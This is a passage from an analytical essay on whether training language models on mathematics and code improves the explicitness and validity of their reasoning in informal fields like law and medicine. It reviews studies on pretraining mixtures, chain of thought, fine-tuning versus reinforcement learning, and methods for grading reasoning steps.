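> 2. A faulty washing machine arrived on 1 March, and the buyer returned it on 3 May.
> 3. The buyer therefore returned it nine weeks after delivery.
> 4. Nine weeks is a reasonable time.
> 5. So the buyer was entitled to return it.

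The buyer and the shop are arguing about step 4, which can't be checked the way the other steps can, even though the whole argument looks as checkable as a worked solution. A reader can compare step 1 with the statute and step 2 with the delivery note, a program can count the days in step 3, and a logic solver can confirm that step 5 follows from the others. If the model had written "Nine weeks is not a reasonable time" in step 4, the solver would have confirmed the opposite conclusion.

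Four of the five steps pass a check, so coverage is 80 percent and step validity is 100 percent, but the case depends on the one step the check doesn't cover. On that step, a court would compare earlier cases and ask how soon the fault should have shown, and a competent lawyer could argue either side. VeriCoT, which translates prose into logic, does not solve this, because a language model supplies any missing premise. Numbering the steps does help the other side find the disputed premise, because it gets its own line.

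Validity also needs a looser definition in such subjects. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores each inference on whether it is clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point. It does not require each step to follow by strict logic, because doctors often reason from probabilities or look for the best explanation. Two doctors can defend different inferences from the same evidence, so a step's score depends partly on the scorer's judgement.

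### Code's share and everyday knowledge

*The Magic Correlations* provides direct evidence on how the share of code relates to accuracy outside programming and mathematics. Its nine mixtures combine three web corpora with three sets of proportions:

| Code | Web text | Curated material, such as Wikipedia and research papers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 45% | 25% | 30% |

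In models with 1 billion parameters, a higher share of code was associated with lower accuracy on HellaSwag (−0.94), which asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday scene, and on PIQA (−0.77), which tests physical common sense. It was associated with higher accuracy on SIQA (0.51), which asks about social situations. The HellaSwag figure is uncertain because the text gives −0.94 for these models, while a figure caption gives −0.80 for them and −0.94 for models with 240 million parameters.

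The paper suggests that code harms physical reasoning because it contains no descriptions of physical interactions, and that it may help with more abstract reasoning. But whenever the share of code rises by 10 points, the share of web text falls by 20 and the share of curated material rises by 10. Because the shares always change in this proportion, a correlation of −0.94 with code is also a correlation of +0.94 with web text. The models may have done worse on HellaSwag because they were trained on fewer web pages about everyday life.

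With only nine mixtures, a correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The HellaSwag and PIQA results meet this threshold, but the SIQA result is compatible with any true correlation from −0.23 to 0.88. The threshold is also too lenient, because it treats the mixtures as independent when they share three web corpora and three levels of code. The study covers 20 benchmarks, so about one would reach significance by chance if code had no effect.

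A correlation doesn't show the size of an effect either. A value of −0.94 means the scores lie close to a falling line, but accuracy could have dropped by one point or by ten. Since every mixture contained at least 25 percent code, the experiment can't show whether some code is better than none.

Some of the correlations changed with model size. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, more code was correlated with lower accuracy in the larger models but with slightly higher accuracy in the smaller ones (a correlation of 0.12). Replacing ordinary web text with text selected for educational value raised accuracy on inference tasks by 5.0 points in the smaller models and lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. Size may not be the only cause, because according to the paper's main text the larger models trained on 52 billion tokens and the smaller ones on 12 billion.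 However, the listed batch sizes and steps imply about 210 billion for both. Either way, results that reverse between these two sizes are a poor guide to models a hundred times larger.

The effect of a mixture can survive later training. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the ranking of the nine mixtures on HellaSwag was almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99 between scores before and after at both model sizes. On a test of word meanings, the correlation for the larger models was −0.43, so mixtures that did well before fine-tuning tended to score below the others afterwards. All these tests compare the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers. The models wrote no reasoning steps, so the study provides no evidence about explicitness or validity.

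### Where written steps improve answers

Writing more explicit steps could still raise accuracy in informal subjects, if such steps help there at all. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues examined 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with an immediate answer. The 1,218 comparisons in these papers showed a clear pattern:

| Type of task | Average gain from a chain of thought |
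|---|---|
| Manipulating symbols | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points |

Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from algebra to law, up to 95 percent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. On the 13 datasets that mainly test knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of these were on MMLU and its harder successor, where most of the gain came from mathematical questions. The significance threshold was very strict, so the analysis may have missed smaller gains.

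To find out why written steps help, Sprague and colleagues had models turn mathematical and logical problems into a Python program or a set of formulas. The model then answered immediately, worked through the program or formulas step by step, or passed them to an interpreter or solver. Having the program or formulas usually accounted for only a small part of the gain. Working through them helped much more, and using the interpreter or solver worked best in most settings. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by letting the model carry out calculations, and the washing machine argument contains only one calculation, the count of days.

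One exception is legal argument in civil procedure, which Sprague and colleagues say requires substantial reasoning. The gain there was among the ten largest that the earlier papers reported outside mathematics and logic. Some legal questions involve applying several rules in sequence, which is more like calculating than like deciding what is reasonable.

These results are partly out of date, because the models wrote steps when a prompt asked for them and had not gone through the reinforcement learning that now produces long derivations. Later comparisons are also mixed outside mathematics. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks but lost on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading. The thinking models were also better at recovering from mistakes on tasks that require computation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The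 Question* (2026) compared pairs of models on questions about what other people believe or feel. The reasoning models clearly did better on one benchmark, but on another they scored lower in every pair. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning lowered scores by 4.8 points on film reviews and raised them by 2.0 points on a harder test of labelling emotions.

None of these studies varied the pretraining mixture. Sprague and colleagues leave open whether pretraining data limits how much written steps can help in informal subjects, or whether training a model to deliberate in a particular way would remove that limit. Even if written steps never improve the answer, a reader may still want them, because a verdict without steps gives the reader no reasoning to check or dispute.

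### Training on mathematics after pretraining

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested carry-over more directly by post-training Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. Every version started from that base model, so the comparison can't show what more mathematics in pretraining would have done.

They used about 47,000 problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate derivations by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that ended in the correct answer. The other way was reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks of each kind:

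| Benchmarks | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, common sense and following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 percent for reinforcement learning in the second row, but the four scores average 51.0. They conclude that mathematical skill carries over well after reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning often harms other abilities. In their survey of more than 20 finished models, those trained with reinforcement learning also transferred better.

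The averages in the second row depend heavily on one planning test, where accuracy rose from 10.7 to 68.6 percent with supervised fine-tuning and to 65.4 percent with reinforcement learning. Without that test, the averages are 36.6 percent before training, 37.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2 after reinforcement learning. The medical questions come closest to an informal professional subject. The score on them was 37.6 percent before training, 34.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 40.2 after reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning was 2.6 points, compared with 26.1 in mathematics.

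Some of the losses may reflect how the model formatted its answers more than a lack of ability. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 2.3 percent on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains made-up information. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the scoring program probably failed to find a usable answer in most of the model's responses.

The style of mathematical reasoning did carry over. Huan and colleagues asked the models to write an email resigning from a job, and counted the words that the original model would have ranked lower. There were 158 after supervised fine-tuning, including "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and "check", compared with 14 after reinforcement learning. This is a single example, and a longer response has more words to count. Still, the supervised fine-tuned model, which lost accuracy outside mathematics, also deliberated more in its writing,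 so a model's reasoning can become more explicit while its answers become less accurate. The added deliberation also doesn't make the email easier to check, because a word like "Wait" makes no claim that a checker could accept or reject.

How widely a model applies a trained behavior may depend on the text that accompanies the examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to put answers to mathematical problems in a box. With examples alone, the model boxed 10.3 percent of its answers to other kinds of question. When the training text also gave a reason for using boxes, the rate rose to 94.5 percent. With a neutral sentence in place of the reason, the rate was between 21.5 and 62.5 percent, so the explanation accounts for only part of the increase. If pretraining works similarly, documents that explain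 why each step is necessary might lead a model to show its reasoning in more subjects than bare worked solutions would, but putting an answer in a box is much easier to imitate than making a sound inference.

### Follow-ups on which gains transfer

Later work has weakened the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer of supervised fine-tuning with the same short training, but longer training gave a different result. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data is suitable. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) examines how the source and amount of fine-tuning data affect this comparison. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), says it is unresolved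 whether supervised fine-tuning teaches new reasoning or mainly the surface form of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning carries gains over to other subjects less reliably than the first results suggested. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematical problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. With supervised fine-tuning, Gemma got worse on everything outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tasks. The models were fine-tuned to imitate derivations from a larger Qwen model, which probably suited the smaller Qwen better than Gemma.

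Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these differences by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Suppose a model facing a certain kind of question calculates with probability 0.3, compares earlier cases with probability 0.5 and works backwards from possible answers with probability 0.2. Mathematical training favours calculating and working backwards. In the limit the theory describes, the model stops comparing cases and the other two strategies keep their original ratio, so their probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The chance of choosing a suitable strategy then doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 if the question needs a calculation, but falls from 0.5 to 0 if only a comparison of cases can answer it.

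The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies shared by all subjects, and real training stops well short of this limit. The general idea has some support. A language model sorted Qwen's derivations on 240 questions by strategy, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before reinforcement learning to 2.66 after it. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model at the same question, so the training did more than make common strategies more common.

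### Measuring carry-over without a checker

Testing whether the gains carry over requires models that differ only in their pretraining mixture, receive the same later training and answer the same questions. None of the studies discussed here had experts grade the steps of informal arguments from such models. But researchers have developed most of the methods needed for this test.

In blind grading, experts would judge every step without knowing which model wrote it. Existing studies each do part of this. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), seven law-faculty experts graded whole answers, but each subject had only one expert, so there was no second grade to compare. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights and assesses whether each of four expected steps is present and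 how thorough it is compared with the court's own reasoning. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores the share of expert-listed steps that a model's explanation covers. Such scores measure how explicit the reasoning is better than they measure whether it is valid, and they can penalise a sound argument that uses different steps.

The main weakness of expert grading is that experts may disagree about the disputed premise. One lawyer may reject "Nine weeks is a reasonable time" as an error while another accepts it, so graders would need a way to mark a step as contestable rather than wrong. Even expert graders of olympiad proofs often give the same proof different marks.

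Cheaper graders, such as language models, have other problems. *GradeLegal* (2026) reports that GPT-5's marks for German public law exams agreed with expert marks as well as human graders' marks did (0.911, where 1 is perfect agreement). But GPT-5 had a sample solution and a marking scheme, which an expert must first write and which don't exist for a new dispute. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a model judge that checks each step of a medical derivation, but only for false facts, so it would miss a true statement that doesn't support the conclusion. The method also splits a response at its numbered lines, or into paragraphs if there are none. If more mathematics in pretraining led a model to number its steps, the error rate could change just because the judge received shorter pieces.

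*Checks of cited sources.* Someone can look up whether a cited case or study exists and whether it supports the claim. This is the most objective of the methods, and it would catch an invented precedent for returning goods after nine weeks. Its main weakness is that an accurate citation may still be irrelevant, outdated or unreliable. Automating the judgement is risky. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models evaluate sources and found that they responded to the style in which a source described its methods but largely missed impossible statistics. Turning on written reasoning in three Claude models and a Qwen model did not help any of them tell impossible statistics from valid ones.

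To test a model's consistency, a researcher changes one fact that should matter and another that should not, then compares the answers. The conclusion should change if the buyer returns the machine after nine years instead of nine weeks, but not if the machine is grey instead of white. The test needs no agreed answer to the original case. But a model can consistently apply a bad rule, such as treating any return within a year as reasonable. Someone also has to decide which facts should matter, and in a hard case that is part of the dispute.

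Sprague and colleagues describe MuSR, a dataset that includes murder mysteries written in ordinary prose. Each mystery is built on the rule that the murderer is the person with a motive, the means and an opportunity. The model sees only the story, but a grader can use this hidden structure to check whether the model identified each element and combined them correctly. Such puzzles could test whether the pretraining mixture affects valid reasoning in prose. However, the puzzle-writer has already fixed the rule and its premises, while the hard part of a legal dispute may be deciding what counts as an opportunity or a reasonable time. A model could therefore do well on the mysteries and still make poor legal arguments.

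### The case for carry-over and the case against it

Mathematical and informal arguments share some operations, such as tracking what is already established, considering separate cases and noticing contradictions. If practice in one setting improves these operations generally, more mathematics or code should help elsewhere. Aryabumi and colleagues found better scores on ordinary-language reasoning with 25 percent code than with none, and Huan and colleagues' model improved outside mathematics after reinforcement learning. Models can also write steps that can be followed in informal subjects. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) gave one model's derivation to another, which reached the same conclusion on 80.5 percent of five-option commonsense questions. The rate was only somewhat higher in mathematics, although the second model often already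 knew the commonsense answers.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea of a shared skill. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Base with mathematics, science, logic or puzzle data. Training on any of the four made the model better at mathematics, but it got better at logic and puzzles mainly by training on those subjects. Even the improvement in mathematics may not come from shared reasoning, since other Qwen models improved at mathematics with random rewards. If training on mathematics does little for formal logic, there is less reason to expect it to help with history or policy.

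Some pretraining results also suggest that the gains don't carry over. Petty and colleagues found that more code made models worse at transforming ordinary sentences, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that pure code competes with knowledge-intensive tasks under a fixed budget. This matters in law and medicine, where an argument often depends on knowing the relevant cases or symptoms. Neither study measured whether written arguments were valid.

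Much of the disagreement depends on what limits a model in these subjects. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) explains why reasoning steps help by assuming that the model can already recognise plausible next steps and only has to choose among them. The paper applies this theory to logic, mathematics and programming, and warns that it may not fit open-ended tasks. If a model reasons badly about law because it loses track of rules and exceptions, practice with mathematical derivations could help, and the gain on civil procedure questions fits this view. If the problem is instead that it can't judge whether a nine-week delay is reasonable, it needs to know how courts have treated similar delays, and replacing legal text with mathematics would leave it with less of that knowledge.
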